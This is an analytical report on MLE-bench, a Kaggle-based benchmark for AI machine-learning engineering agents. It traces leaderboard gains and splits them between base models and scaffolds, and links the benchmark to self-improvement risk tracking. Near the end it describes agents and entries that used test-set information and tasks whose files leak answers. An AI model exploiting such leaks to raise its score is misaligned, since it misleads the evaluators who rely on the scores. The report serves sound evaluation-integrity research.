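# Score growth on machine learning research benchmarks after model release, and its causes

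## What MLE-bench measures and what a scaffold adds

MLE-bench is a benchmark for machine learning engineering, the practical work of preparing data, training a predictive model and finding out why it performs worse than it should. OpenAI released it in October 2024. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (*MLE-bench*, 2024) assembled it from 75 past contests on Kaggle, a website where organisations post datasets and prediction problems that anyone may compete to solve. The best AI system in their paper did well enough to earn a medal in about 17% of the contests. By February 2026 the public leaderboard had entries above 60%, and many of the gains came from independent teams using models already on the market. The source of the improvement is hard to identify because each score depends on both a language model and the many other parts of the system that runs it.

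### From Kaggle contest to offline task

In a Kaggle contest, the host publishes a training set with answers and a test set without them. Competitors train a model on the training set, use it to predict the test set's answers, and upload the predictions. Kaggle scores the predictions with a metric the host chose in advance, ranks the teams, and awards bronze, silver and gold medals to those near the top.

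Chan and colleagues started from 5,673 completed Kaggle contests. They dropped community-organised contests, which Kaggle vets less strictly, and screened the remaining 586 by hand for clear instructions, a metric that a program can compute locally, and training and test data from the same distribution. The last condition matters because Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a contest closes. In those cases, the only labelled data available is the old training set, so they split a new test set from it.

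By default, MLE-bench holds back a tenth of a contest's labelled training data as its test set. In a contest to identify dog breeds from photographs, competitors had 10,222 labelled photographs to learn from and 10,357 unlabelled ones to identify. MLE-bench uses about 1,020 of the labelled photographs as its test set and leaves the other 9,200 or so for training. Some contests are split differently. The contest on New York taxi fares had 55 million training rows and an original test set of only 9,914, so the new test set also has 9,914 rows. The contest on reading ink in ancient scrolls had three training samples, and one of them became the test set.

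The new test sets make the comparison with human competitors approximate. Chan and colleagues checked that the example submission for a contest scored similarly on the old and new test sets, which is somewhat reassuring. They also note that an agent today has better tools than people had when many of these contests ran. The humans, however, often had weeks or months to work.

Each task consists of a description, the data, a grading program, and a snapshot of the contest's final human ranking (Kaggle's "Private" leaderboard). The AI system must submit a file of predictions. It may check the file's format any number of times, but the checker never returns a score. The predictions must come from a model that the system has trained for the task. The rules forbid writing in answers from its own knowledge or looking up other people's solutions.

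The grading program computes the metric and finds the place that this result would have earned in the old ranking. Whether the place deserves a medal depends on how many teams took part:

| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 places |
| 250–999 | top 100 places | top 50 places | top 10 places + 0.2% |
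| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 places + 0.2% |

The cut-off for bronze is 48th place in a contest with 120 teams, 100th place (the top 12.5%) with 800 teams, and 300th place with 3,000. The "+ 0.2%" for gold means one extra place for every 500 teams. These are Kaggle's rules, and MLE-bench applies them even to contests that awarded no medals at the time.

The headline number is the medal rate, the percentage of attempts that would have earned at least bronze. This is a demanding measure, since only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle contests. A submission that misses bronze by one place counts the same as no submission, so a small improvement can add a whole medal or nothing, depending on how close the earlier result was to the cutoff.

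### Splits, default settings and the standard error

Chan and colleagues sorted the tasks by how long they thought an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, not counting model training time. They rated 22 tasks low complexity (under two hours), 38 medium (two to ten hours) and 15 high (more than ten hours). The low-complexity tasks also make up MLE-bench Lite, which many teams run alone because it needs 158 GB of data instead of the full benchmark's 3.3 TB.

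In the recommended setting, an agent has 24 hours per task on a machine with 36 virtual processors, 440 GB of memory and one Nvidia A10, a mid-range graphics processor with 24 GB of memory. One pass through all 75 tasks takes 1,800 GPU-hours. In the benchmark's code repository, OpenAI asks teams to report any departure from these defaults but does not require teams to follow them. It also asks for at least three seeds (complete, independent runs), because agents' results vary a lot between runs even though grading is deterministic.

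Teams report the mean of these runs plus or minus one standard error, which is the standard deviation between runs divided by the square root of their number. For example, a leaderboard entry of 4.89 ± 0.44% from three runs of 75 tasks corresponds to 11 medals in 225 attempts. If the runs won 4, 4 and 3 medals, the standard deviation would be 0.58 medals and the standard error 0.33 medals, or 0.44 percentage points. An entry with ± 0.00 means that every run won the same number of medals. The standard error reflects only random variation between runs, so a task flaw that lets every run win a medal raises the mean without increasing the standard error.

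### One task, step by step

A base model, such as GPT-4o, takes in text and returns text. Its weights, the numbers that training produced, stay fixed throughout. To compete in a Kaggle contest it needs a program around it that sends it the task, runs the code it writes, stores the results and determines what to ask for next. That program is the scaffold. The agent is the two running together, and only agents have MLE-bench scores. (Usage in the literature varies: Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, use "agent" sometimes for the scaffold and sometimes for the whole system.)

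AIDE, the scaffold that Jiang and colleagues built at Weco AI, is a good example because its loop is short. Suppose it gets the dog-breed task.

1. AIDE first collects drafts. It sends the base model the task description and a short preview of the data, and asks for a brief plan and a single Python script that carries it out. The default in Weco's *AIDE ML*, the public version of the code, is five drafts. One might fine-tune a small image-recognition network, another might fit a simple classifier on top of a large one.
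2. It runs each script. A script trains on part of the 9,200 photographs, measures its accuracy on the rest (the validation score), and writes out predictions for the test photographs. AIDE stores the script and its score as a node in a tree.
3. If a script crashes, AIDE sends the error log back to the base model and asks for a repair, up to a set number of repairs in a row. Chan and colleagues allowed 20.
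4. Once it has enough drafts and no repairs pending, AIDE takes the working script with the best validation score and asks for exactly one change, such as a different optimiser. The new script becomes a child of the old one in the tree, and since only one thing has changed, the difference in score is the effect of that change.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until time runs out. AIDE then returns the script with the best validation score, and that script's predictions are the submission.

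Jiang and colleagues write the loop as follows. Let $T$ be the tree, $h$ the function that runs a script and returns its validation score, $\pi$ the rule that picks the script to work on, and $\Sigma$ a summary of earlier attempts. At each step $n$:

$$s_n = f(s, \Sigma(T_{n-1})), \qquad v_n = h(s_n), \qquad s \leftarrow \pi(T_n)$$

and at the end AIDE returns the script with the highest $h$. The base model under test does its work inside $f$, where it writes or rewrites one script. The rule $\pi$ is a few lines of fixed logic: draft, then debug, then improve the best. The summary $\Sigma$ keeps each prompt short, so the model never has to read 24 hours of its own history, which would eventually overflow the amount of text it can take in at once.

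Two details blur the division between model and scaffold. First, in OpenAI's runs a fixed version of GPT-4o read the output of every script, whichever model was being tested, so the "o1-preview" agent also used GPT-4o. Chan and colleagues expected this to matter little because that step is mostly formatting. Second, AIDE picks its final answer by validation score, which only estimates the test score. In longer runs it sometimes lost medals it had already won because it settled on the wrong script.

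### The 2024 baselines

Chan and colleagues tried GPT-4o in AIDE and in two general-purpose scaffolds. MLAB is the research agent from an earlier benchmark, MLAgentBench, and OpenHands is an open platform for software agents. In both, the model chooses its own next action from a set of tools. They then kept AIDE and changed the model. The repository's leaderboard has these medal rates for the October 2024 entries, in per cent:

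| Scaffold | Base model | Low | Medium | High | All 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 35.9 | 8.5 | 11.7 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| AIDE | GPT-4o | 18.6 | 3.1 | 8.2 | 8.6 ± 0.5 |
| AIDE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.7 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 7.6 ± 1.6 |
| AIDE | Llama 3.1 405B | 10.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 3.3 ± 0.4 |
| OpenHands | GPT-4o | 12.1 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 4.9 ± 0.4 |
| MLAB | GPT-4o | 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 ± 0.3 |

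The figures in the paper differ slightly but are in the same order: 16.9% for AIDE with o1-preview, and 8.7%, 4.4% and 0.8% for GPT-4o in AIDE, OpenHands and MLAB.

Switching GPT-4o from OpenHands to AIDE multiplied its medal rate by about 1.8, and switching it from MLAB to AIDE multiplied the rate by more than five. Within AIDE, replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview, a newer model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, doubled the medal rate. So in the first published results, the choice of scaffold already mattered about as much as the choice between two generations of model. Nobody ran o1-preview in OpenHands for the paper, so the results don't show whether it would have gained as much there.

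AIDE's lead over the other two scaffolds is mostly in the quality of its submissions, since all three agents produced valid submissions at roughly similar rates (55% of attempts for AIDE, 52% for OpenHands, 44% for MLAB). MLAB and OpenHands tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to use the full 24 hours. MLAB also opened files thousands of lines long, which filled the model's context window. AIDE kept prompting for improvements. The three scaffolds therefore used very different amounts of compute under the same nominal budget, and some of AIDE's advantage came from using the time available.

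Jiang and colleagues report a larger difference on the Lite tasks, where o1-preview won medals in 7.6% of attempts without AIDE and 36.4% with it. Most of them work for the company that makes AIDE, so they have an interest in the result, and part of the gap is presumably due to repetition alone.

AIDE also had the advantage of being designed for Kaggle-style problems. Chan and colleagues had modified the version in the table, for example by making it treat any script that failed to write a submission file as broken. In their conference slides, they conclude that agents don't "just work" and that it is easy to underestimate what a model can do, because the scaffolds were still immature. This amounts to a prediction that the same models' scores would rise.

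### Why the score matters for safety

OpenAI also uses MLE-bench to assess safety risks. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy under which it tests its models for severe risks, tracks three categories of capability, one of which is AI self-improvement. The concern is that AI systems that speed up AI research could also make human control harder. Chan and colleagues write that agents able to do open-ended research at the level of improving their own training code could advance the strongest models much faster than human researchers do. In April 2026, OpenAI listed MLE-bench under self-improvement in the system card for GPT-5.5, the safety report that accompanies the model's release. By July 2026, it had switched to MLE-Bench Revised for GPT-5.6. The revised benchmark has 72 problems, allows up to three scored submissions per task and uses a percentile scale instead of medals. Its scores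 are not comparable with the older medal rates.

MLE-bench may not be a good sign of self-improvement, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Kaggle competitions provide a clean dataset and a clear metric, whereas real AI research includes working out the problem and the metric, so an agent could do very well on MLE-bench and still be a poor researcher. But an agent that fails at most of these tasks probably cannot yet automate much of the engineering in AI research. A low score before release is therefore somewhat reassuring, though how reassuring depends on whether the score stays low.

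### What a higher score can mean

A score is a function $S(m, c, b, D)$, where $m$ is the base model, $c$ the scaffold, $b$ the run budget (the hours, hardware, attempts and model calls the agent may use) and $D$ the tasks as released, including their flaws. Some of those flaws reveal test answers. When a later entry scores higher than an earlier one, the model, scaffold or budget may have changed, and the agent may also have exploited something in $D$ that earlier agents did not.

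Newer models can also pose a contamination problem, because Kaggle solutions are public and a model may have read them in training. Chan and colleagues tested GPT-4o for this by rewriting the task descriptions to make the contests hard to recognise, and its medal rate barely changed (8.5% before, 8.4% after). They do not claim the same for later models.

The most important quantity for judging pre-release tests is the post-release gain, which is the rise in the best published score of one unchanged base model $m$ after its release. For the models in the 2024 table, the gain is measured from the first published score, since all of them were already available when the benchmark appeared. Because only $m$ is held fixed, a post-release gain may come from a better scaffold, a larger budget or leaked answers, and two leaderboard scores are not enough to tell these apart. Chan and colleagues changed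 the scaffold or the model one at a time and kept the hours, hardware and tasks the same, but teams that submitted results later could change everything at once.

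## Scores on the public leaderboard with the model or the scaffold held fixed

Teams enter the public leaderboard by running their own agents on the 75 tasks and submitting the grading reports, along with the base model they used and the hours they allowed per task. The leaderboard doesn't list hardware or scaffold version, and some teams have published neither code nor a paper. However, several entries share a base model and several share a scaffold, so some comparisons are between entries that differ mainly in scaffold or mainly in model.

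### The leaderboard from October 2024 to March 2026

The last column of the table below gives the month when the public could first use the base model, including as a preview. A dagger marks each entry that set a new record.

| Date on the board | Agent | Base model | Hours per task | Medal rate, all 75 tasks (%) | Model released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Oct 2024 | AIDE | GPT-4o | 24 | 8.63 | Aug 2024 |
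| 8 Oct 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | 17.12 † | Sep 2024 |
| 14 May 2025 | R&D-Agent | o1-preview | 24 | 22.40 † | Sep 2024 |
| 15 May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 24 | 31.60 † | Apr 2025 |
| 17 Jun 2025 | ML-Master | DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 29.33 | Jan 2025 |
| 28 Jul 2025 | Neo | undisclosed | 36 | 34.22 † | unknown |
| 15 Aug 2025 | R&D-Agent | o3 + GPT-4.1 | 24 | 30.22 | Apr 2025 |
| 12 Sep 2025 | InternAgent | DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 36.44 † | Jan 2025 |
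| 26 Sep 2025 | R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 12 | 35.11 | Aug 2025 |
| 6 Oct 2025 | Operand ensemble | GPT-5 (low effort) | 24 | 39.56 † | Aug 2025 |
| 10 Oct 2025 | Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 43.56 † | Mar 2025 |
| 3 Nov 2025 | MLE-STAR-Pro-1.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 | 38.67 | Mar 2025 |
| 10 Nov 2025 | Thesis | GPT-5-Codex | 24 | 48.44 † | Sep 2025 |
| 25 Nov 2025 | MLE-STAR-Pro-1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 44.00 | Mar 2025 |
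| 7 Dec 2025 | Leeroo | Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 50.67 † | Nov 2025 |
| 16 Dec 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 24 | 56.44 † | Dec 2025 |
| 27 Dec 2025 | Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 59.56 † | Mar 2025 |
| 5 Jan 2026 | PiEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 52.00 | Nov 2025 |
| 5 Jan 2026 | PiEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 61.33 † | Nov 2025 |
| 25 Jan 2026 | MARS | Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 56.00 | Nov 2025 |
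| 14 Feb 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 61.33 | Nov 2025 |
| 17 Feb 2026 | MARS+ | Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 62.67 † | Nov 2025 |
| 23 Feb 2026 | Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 64.44 † | Nov 2025 |
| 6 Mar 2026 | AIBuildAI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 | 63.11 | Feb 2026 |

The table leaves out four of the weaker 2024 baselines, as well as Disarray (77.78%) and LoongFlow (62.66%), which the maintainers moved to a separate list after the teams behind them disclosed that the agents had used test-set information. OpenAI has logged faults in eleven of the tasks but postponed the repairs to a planned second version of the benchmark, so that old and new entries stay comparable. All of these scores are therefore for the original tasks, including the faulty ones.

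The best medal rate rose by 47 points in sixteen months. In the first seven months, no entry beat the 2024 baselines, and 21 of the 47 points came between October 2025 and February 2026.

Six of the records went to an agent whose base model was older than one already on the board. The three in 2026 mean little, because they all used Gemini 3 Pro, which came out only a month before DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The gaps were wider in 2025. InternAgent took the record in September with DeepSeek-R1, which came out three months before o3, the model in AIRA-dojo. Baidu's Famou-Agent overtook a GPT-5 agent in October with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its second version took the record again in December with the same model, when the board already had entries with Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The September and October cases are only suggestive, because an older model isn't always weaker at this kind of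 work. The December case is stronger, because Gemini 3 Pro beats Gemini 2.5 Pro wherever someone has run both in the same scaffold.

The leaderboard then stopped changing, and 64.44% was still the top score when *ScienceFlow* (ScienceFlow Team, Huawei Noah's Ark Lab, 2026) reproduced it in August 2026. Higher scores now appear in papers instead. *ScienceFlow* reports 70.22% for its own scaffold with DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, and lists 65.3% for a later run of MLEvolve and 64.9% for a scaffold called Iris with Claude Opus 4.6. The 70.22% isn't fully comparable with the other scores, because the team used a repaired version of one speech-recognition task and up to two graphics processors per run. The repaired task can account for at most 1.3 points, since it is one of 75 tasks. The second processor may matter more, since the paper reports 63.56% for the same scaffold with only one.

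### One base model in successive scaffolds

Five base models have entries from more than one date. The table compares each model's first entry with its best later one.

| Base model | First entry | Best later entry | Gain (points) | Time between | Other known differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | AIDE, 17.12 | R&D-Agent, 22.40 | 5.3 | 31 weeks | both 24 hours; weaker machine later |
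| DeepSeek-R1 | ML-Master, 29.33 | InternAgent, 36.44 | 7.1 | 12 weeks | both 12 hours; similar machines |
| GPT-5 | R&D-Agent, 35.11 | Operand, 39.56 | 4.4 | 10 days | 12 hours, then 24; helper models later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Famou-Agent, 43.56 | Famou-Agent 2.0, 59.56 | 16.0 | 11 weeks | both 24 hours; same machine |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Leeroo, 50.67 | Famou-Agent 2.0, 64.44 | 13.8 | 11 weeks | both 24 hours; helper models earlier |

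Every model gained after its first entry, but the comparisons aren't equally good. The o1-preview gain can't come from more time or better hardware, since Microsoft's R&D-Agent had the same 24 hours, an older graphics card and a third of the processors. The gain is about four medals per run of 75 tasks, nearly three of them on low-complexity tasks and one on high-complexity tasks. On the 38 medium tasks, o1-preview's medal rate barely changed, from 8.5% to 9.0%.

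The two DeepSeek-R1 scores come from unrelated teams that used the same number of hours and similar hardware. I would trust this pair most of the five if the leaderboard listed which version of R1 each team ran. It doesn't, and DeepSeek released an updated version under the same name in May 2025.

The GPT-5 gain is weak evidence for a better scaffold. Operand's agent had twice the hours and some help from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, although it ran GPT-5 at low effort. Fractal's PiEvolve has two entries from the same day with the same model, and the 24-hour entry scored 9.3 points higher than the 12-hour one, which suggests that extra hours alone can add more than twice the GPT-5 gain.

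Gemini 2.5 Pro has the largest gain, 36 more medals in 225 attempts. The base model, the hours and the machine stayed the same, so Baidu's changes between October and December were in the scaffold. Eight of the twelve extra medals per run are on medium tasks, where R&D-Agent had barely improved o1-preview's results. These entries are disputed. Code that Baidu published appears to feed test scores back into the search, but the team says its agent used only validation data. If the code did run that way, the gain from the scaffold includes any help the agent got from the test scores.

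Leeroo, the first entry with Gemini 3 Pro, probably has too low a score. When a team submits fewer than three complete runs, the board counts the missing ones as failures, and Leeroo's score has that adjustment. *MARS* (Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) lists Leeroo's valid-submission rate and medal rate as both 50.7%, so every attempt either won a medal or counted as having no valid submission. PiEvolve scored 61.33% four weeks after Leeroo, a gain of 10.7 points, though its score has the same adjustment. Both agents also used GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini in some modules.

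Hardware accounts for part of the rest. MARS, a scaffold by Chen and colleagues at Google, reached 56.0% with Gemini 3 Pro on one A100 GPU. Their variant MARS+, which runs two searches at once on two faster H100s with four times as many CPUs, reached 62.7%. The leaderboard lists them as two agents with the same model and 24-hour running time.

These gains are all measured from a model's first entry on the board, which can come long after its release. ML-Master's score with DeepSeek-R1 appeared five months after the model's release, and Famou-Agent's score with Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared more than six months after that model's release. By then teams had built much better scaffolds than the ones from 2024, so the first entry already includes a good deal of elicitation. Chen and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in AIDE, the October 2024 scaffold, and it won medals in 23.1% of attempts. The best Gemini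 2.5 Pro entry on the board is 36 points higher. The two results came from different machines, and the dispute over Famou-Agent applies here too, but no other published comparison on MLE-bench shows as large a gain for an unchanged model.

### One scaffold with successive base models

Three scaffolds on the board have entries with more than one base model.

| Scaffold | Base model | Hours | Low | Medium | High | All 75 |
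|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | GPT-4o | 24 | 18.6 | 3.1 | 8.2 | 8.63 |
| AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | 35.9 | 8.5 | 11.7 | 17.12 |
| R&D-Agent | o1-preview | 24 | 48.2 | 9.0 | 18.7 | 22.40 |
| R&D-Agent | o3 + GPT-4.1 | 24 | 51.5 | 19.3 | 26.7 | 30.22 |
| R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 12 | 68.2 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 35.11 |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 75.8 | 57.9 | 40.0 | 59.56 |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 80.3 | 64.0 | 42.2 | 64.44 |

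Chan and colleagues ran AIDE with o1-preview and GPT-4o under identical conditions, and o1-preview scored 8.5 points higher. The R&D-Agent entries are a less controlled comparison. The first used o1-preview alone, the second split the work between o3 and GPT-4.1, and the third had half the hours. Microsoft could also have changed the scaffold in the four months between the first and third entries, and the leaderboard would not show it.

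According to the table in Chen and colleagues, R&D-Agent with GPT-5 made valid submissions on exactly 40 of 75 tasks (53.3%) in every run. Either the agent failed on the same number of tasks each time or the team never attempted some of them. When it made a valid submission, it won a medal about two times in three. The 12.7-point gain from o1-preview to GPT-5 in this scaffold therefore probably underestimates what the newer model added.

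Famou-Agent 2.0 scored 4.9 points higher with Gemini 3 Pro than with Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a standard error of about 1.5. This is the leaderboard's only comparison of two models in a scaffold from the end of 2025. A similar comparison is possible for MLEvolve, a scaffold from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. *MLEvolve* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports 65.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro in 12 hours, while the leaderboard lists 61.33% with Gemini 3 Pro, also in 12 hours and on the same kind of machine. The scaffold's code may have changed in the four months between the two results, so the newer model may account for only part of the 4-point difference.

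Du and colleagues also ran MLEvolve with four base models on a small set of tasks and recorded what share of the human competitors each one beat. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best on images (70.7%), GPT-5.5 on language (96.1%) and Kimi K2.6 on audio (99.3%). The effect of swapping models within one scaffold therefore depends on the mix of tasks, which in MLE-bench leans towards images.

There is also less room to improve than the overall rates suggest. PiEvolve, Famou-Agent 2.0, Iris, ScienceFlow, and MLEvolve with each of its two models all score 80.3% on the 22 low-complexity tasks, which corresponds to 18, 18 and 17 medals in three runs. These six results cover base models from three developers. ScienceFlow, for example, won no medal in the dog-breed contest in any of its three runs. A better model or scaffold now raises scores almost entirely on the medium- and high-complexity tasks, and a swap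 that adds five points today might have added more when agents still failed to win medals on half of the low-complexity tasks.

### Splitting a gain when both parts changed

Most neighbouring entries on the board differ in both model and scaffold. If the budget and the tasks stay the same, the score depends only on the model and the scaffold and can be written $S(m, c)$. An old agent has $m_0$ and $c_0$, and a new one has $m_1$ and $c_1$. The total gain is

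$$\Delta = S(m_1, c_1) - S(m_0, c_0).$$

To divide it, one can imagine changing the model first and the scaffold afterwards:

$$\Delta = \underbrace{[S(m_1, c_0) - S(m_0, c_0)]}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{[S(m_1, c_1) - S(m_1, c_0)]}_{\text{scaffold}}$$

One can equally well change the scaffold first:

$$\Delta = \underbrace{[S(m_0, c_1) - S(m_0, c_0)]}_{\text{scaffold}} + \underbrace{[S(m_1, c_1) - S(m_0, c_1)]}_{\text{model}}$$

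Both sums are correct, but they generally give the model different amounts. The difference between the two amounts is the interaction,

$$I = S(m_1, c_1) - S(m_1, c_0) - S(m_0, c_1) + S(m_0, c_0).$$

If a good scaffold helps a good model more than a weak one, $I$ is positive and is credited to whichever part changes second. If either improvement alone would have won the same medals, $I$ is negative and the part that changes first gets more of the credit.

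The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing joint winnings among players, removes the dependence on order by averaging over all orders. With two factors it gives

$$\phi_{\text{model}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[S(m_1, c_0) - S(m_0, c_0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[S(m_1, c_1) - S(m_0, c_1)\big]$$

and the same expression for the scaffold with the roles exchanged. The two shares add up to $\Delta$, and each takes half of the interaction. Half is a convention, chosen because nothing favours either part, and no experiment could show that it is the true split.

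The formula needs all four scores. Chen and colleagues have them, because they ran two older scaffolds next to MARS with both Gemini models. They gave every agent 24 hours on one A100 and ran all 75 tasks three times:

| Scaffold | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Gain from the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 23.1 ± 0.4 | 32.4 ± 2.5 | 9.3 |
| AIRA-dojo | 24.4 ± 1.2 | 37.8 ± 2.5 | 13.4 |
| MARS | 43.1 ± 1.6 | 56.0 ± 1.5 | 12.9 |

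The score is 32.9 points higher for MARS with Gemini 3 Pro than for AIDE with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Changing the model first adds 9.3 points, and then changing the scaffold adds 23.6. In the opposite order, the scaffold adds 20.0 points and the model 12.9. The interaction, which is the difference between the model's gains in the two orders, is 3.6 points. Averaging the two orders gives Shapley shares of 11.1 points for the model and 21.8 for the scaffold, so the model accounts for about a third of the gain.

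With AIRA-dojo, Meta's scaffold, as the end point instead of MARS, the total gain is only 14.7 points, and the Shapley shares are about 11.3 points for the model and 3.4 for the scaffold. The model's percentage of the gain rises from a third to three quarters, although its contribution in points hardly changes, so the percentage mostly reflects how good the end-point scaffold is.

In these data, the order in which the model and scaffold are changed matters less than the choice of end points. The interaction is 3.6 points for MARS (standard error about 3.3) and 4.1 points for AIRA-dojo (standard error about 3.8), so neither is clearly different from zero. Even the sign of the interaction depends on whether gains are measured in points or as ratios. Gemini 3 Pro gains more points from MARS than Gemini 2.5 Pro does, but its score rises by a smaller factor (1.7 against 1.9).

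The scaffold's share may be somewhat overstated. Chen and colleagues built MARS, so they had good reason to tune it well and presumably put less work into the other two scaffolds.

Teams also change the run budget, and the same rule extends to three or more factors. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ factors that changed, and $v(T)$ the score when only the factors in the subset $T$ have their new values. Then the share of factor $i$ is

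$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n - |T| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big].$$

For model, scaffold and budget together, that means running eight agents and averaging over the six orders in which the three can be changed. Nobody has published results for all eight on the full benchmark.

### Two routes through the board

The R&D-Agent and AIDE entries overlap at o1-preview, which makes it possible to get from an October 2024 agent to a September 2025 one by changing one part at a time:

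1. AIDE with GPT-4o to AIDE with o1-preview: 8.63 to 17.12, a model gain of 8.5 points.
2. AIDE with o1-preview to R&D-Agent with o1-preview: 17.12 to 22.40, a scaffold gain of 5.3 points.
3. R&D-Agent with o1-preview to R&D-Agent with GPT-5: 22.40 to 35.11, a model gain of 12.7 points.

Model changes account for 21.2 of the 26.5 points, or 80%. This share depends on measuring the scaffold gain with o1-preview, the middle model in the sequence. Measuring it with GPT-4o or GPT-5 instead would require a score for R&D-Agent with GPT-4o or for AIDE with GPT-5, and the leaderboard has neither. As a rough test, suppose GPT-5 would score about 23.1% in AIDE, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did for Chen and colleagues. The scaffold gain measured with GPT-5 would then be 12.0 points instead of 5.3, and the models' share would fall to 55%.

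The Gemini 2.5 Pro entries show the opposite. They gained 16 points between October and December 2025 with the model unchanged, so the whole gain came from the scaffold. Gemini 3 Pro at first seemed to add little. In early January 2026 its best entry was only 1.8 points above the best Gemini 2.5 Pro entry. By late February the gap had widened to 4.9 points, when Baidu put Gemini 3 Pro into the scaffold that already held the Gemini 2.5 Pro record.

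Someone could accurately cite the first route on the leaderboard as evidence that models drive the scores, or the second as evidence that scaffolds do. But the routes cover different periods and compare different scaffolds, and the first includes three generations of model while the second includes one.

A proper division would need two models that both appear in the same two scaffolds. The grid below has the board's entries for the relevant agents, with a dash where there is no entry:

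| Scaffold | GPT-4o | o1-preview | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 4.89 | – | – | – | – |
| AIDE | 8.63 | 17.12 | – | – | – |
| R&D-Agent | – | 22.40 | 35.11 | – | – |
| MLE-STAR-Pro-1.5 | – | – | – | 44.00 | – |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 | – | – | – | 59.56 | 64.44 |
| MARS | – | – | – | – | 56.00 |

No two rows have numbers in the same two columns, even counting the entries I left out of the grid. Several squares are missing one run. The easiest to complete is Famou-Agent 2.0 and MARS with the two Gemini models, because Chen and colleagues published the missing MARS score, 43.1%, in their paper. Gemini 3 Pro scores 12.9 points higher than the other Gemini model in MARS and 4.9 points higher in Famou-Agent 2.0. The interaction is about −8 points, which is larger than the noise between runs. However, the two scaffolds ran on different machines and one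 of them is under dispute, so the negative sign may have causes other than the models and scaffolds. A negative interaction would fit with scores crowding near the top on the easy tasks.

### A 2024 model in a 2026 scaffold

The most informative missing run would put a model from 2024 in a scaffold from 2026, which nobody has entered. It would complete a two-by-two comparison of old and new models and scaffolds that covers the board's whole history. The other three runs exist, if one accepts some difference in hardware. AIDE scored 17.1% with o1-preview in October 2024 and 32.4% with Gemini 3 Pro in a run by Chen and colleagues, and Famou-Agent 2.0 scored 64.4% with Gemini 3 Pro. The total gain from the first of these runs to the last is 47.3 points.

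Changing the model first gives 15.3 points to the model and 32.0 to the scaffold. For the other order, call the missing score $x$, the medal rate of o1-preview in the 2026 scaffold. The Shapley share of the scaffold is then

$$\phi_{\text{scaffold}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(64.4 - 32.4) + (x - 17.1)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(14.9 + x).$$

If o1-preview scored 25%, a little above its best published result, the scaffold would account for 20 points, or 42% of the gain. If it scored 50%, the scaffold would account for 32 points, or 69%. Nothing published so far narrows this range much. R&D-Agent did little to improve o1-preview's score on the medium tasks, which suggests a low $x$. But R&D-Agent dates from spring 2025, and the big gains on medium tasks came later.

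The difference $x - 17.1$ would also be o1-preview's gain over more than a year of outside work after its release. The best published figure for that gain is currently 5.3 points, from a scaffold only seven months newer.

The run would not need much compute by the standards of the field. Three runs of the 22 low-complexity tasks take about 1,600 GPU-hours at the default 24 hours, though the medium tasks would be more informative. Choosing a model is harder, because outsiders can test a hosted model like o1-preview only while its developer still serves it. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 3.3% in AIDE, so anyone with enough hardware can still run the same model.

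MLEvolve includes a library of recommended models for each type of task, which Du and colleagues compiled partly from competition platforms. A 2024 model in MLEvolve would therefore have advice written after its training ended. A scaffold without such a library would more cleanly measure how much an old model gains from better search and debugging, and running both would show how much of the gain comes from newer information.

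## Leaks, compute budgets and reporting choices behind the leaderboard scores

A leaderboard score depends on the model and the scaffold, but also on the run budget, flaws in the tasks, and how the team chooses to turn its runs into a single number. These other factors matter for attribution when they favour some entries over others. If later entries tend to have more hours or find more leaked answers, readers will mistakenly credit the extra medals to their models or scaffolds. A factor that affects every entry at random makes the scores noisier without favouring models or scaffolds as the explanation.

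### Four tasks that give away their answers

Chan and colleagues keep a list of the benchmark's known faults in its repository, and four of the eleven tasks on the list leak their answers. In one, the agent predicts whether a stranger's online request for a free pizza succeeded, but a field in the data reveals the outcome by giving the username of the person who sent the pizza, if known. The maintainers want to drop this task. Another asks the agent to recognise gestures in recordings, but the test recordings come with files that contain the labels. In the third, the agent outlines structures in images of kidney tissue, and a small file beside each test image makes a near-perfect score trivial. In the fourth, the agent estimates a smartphone's position from satellite signals, and a log file in the test data makes a perfect score trivial.

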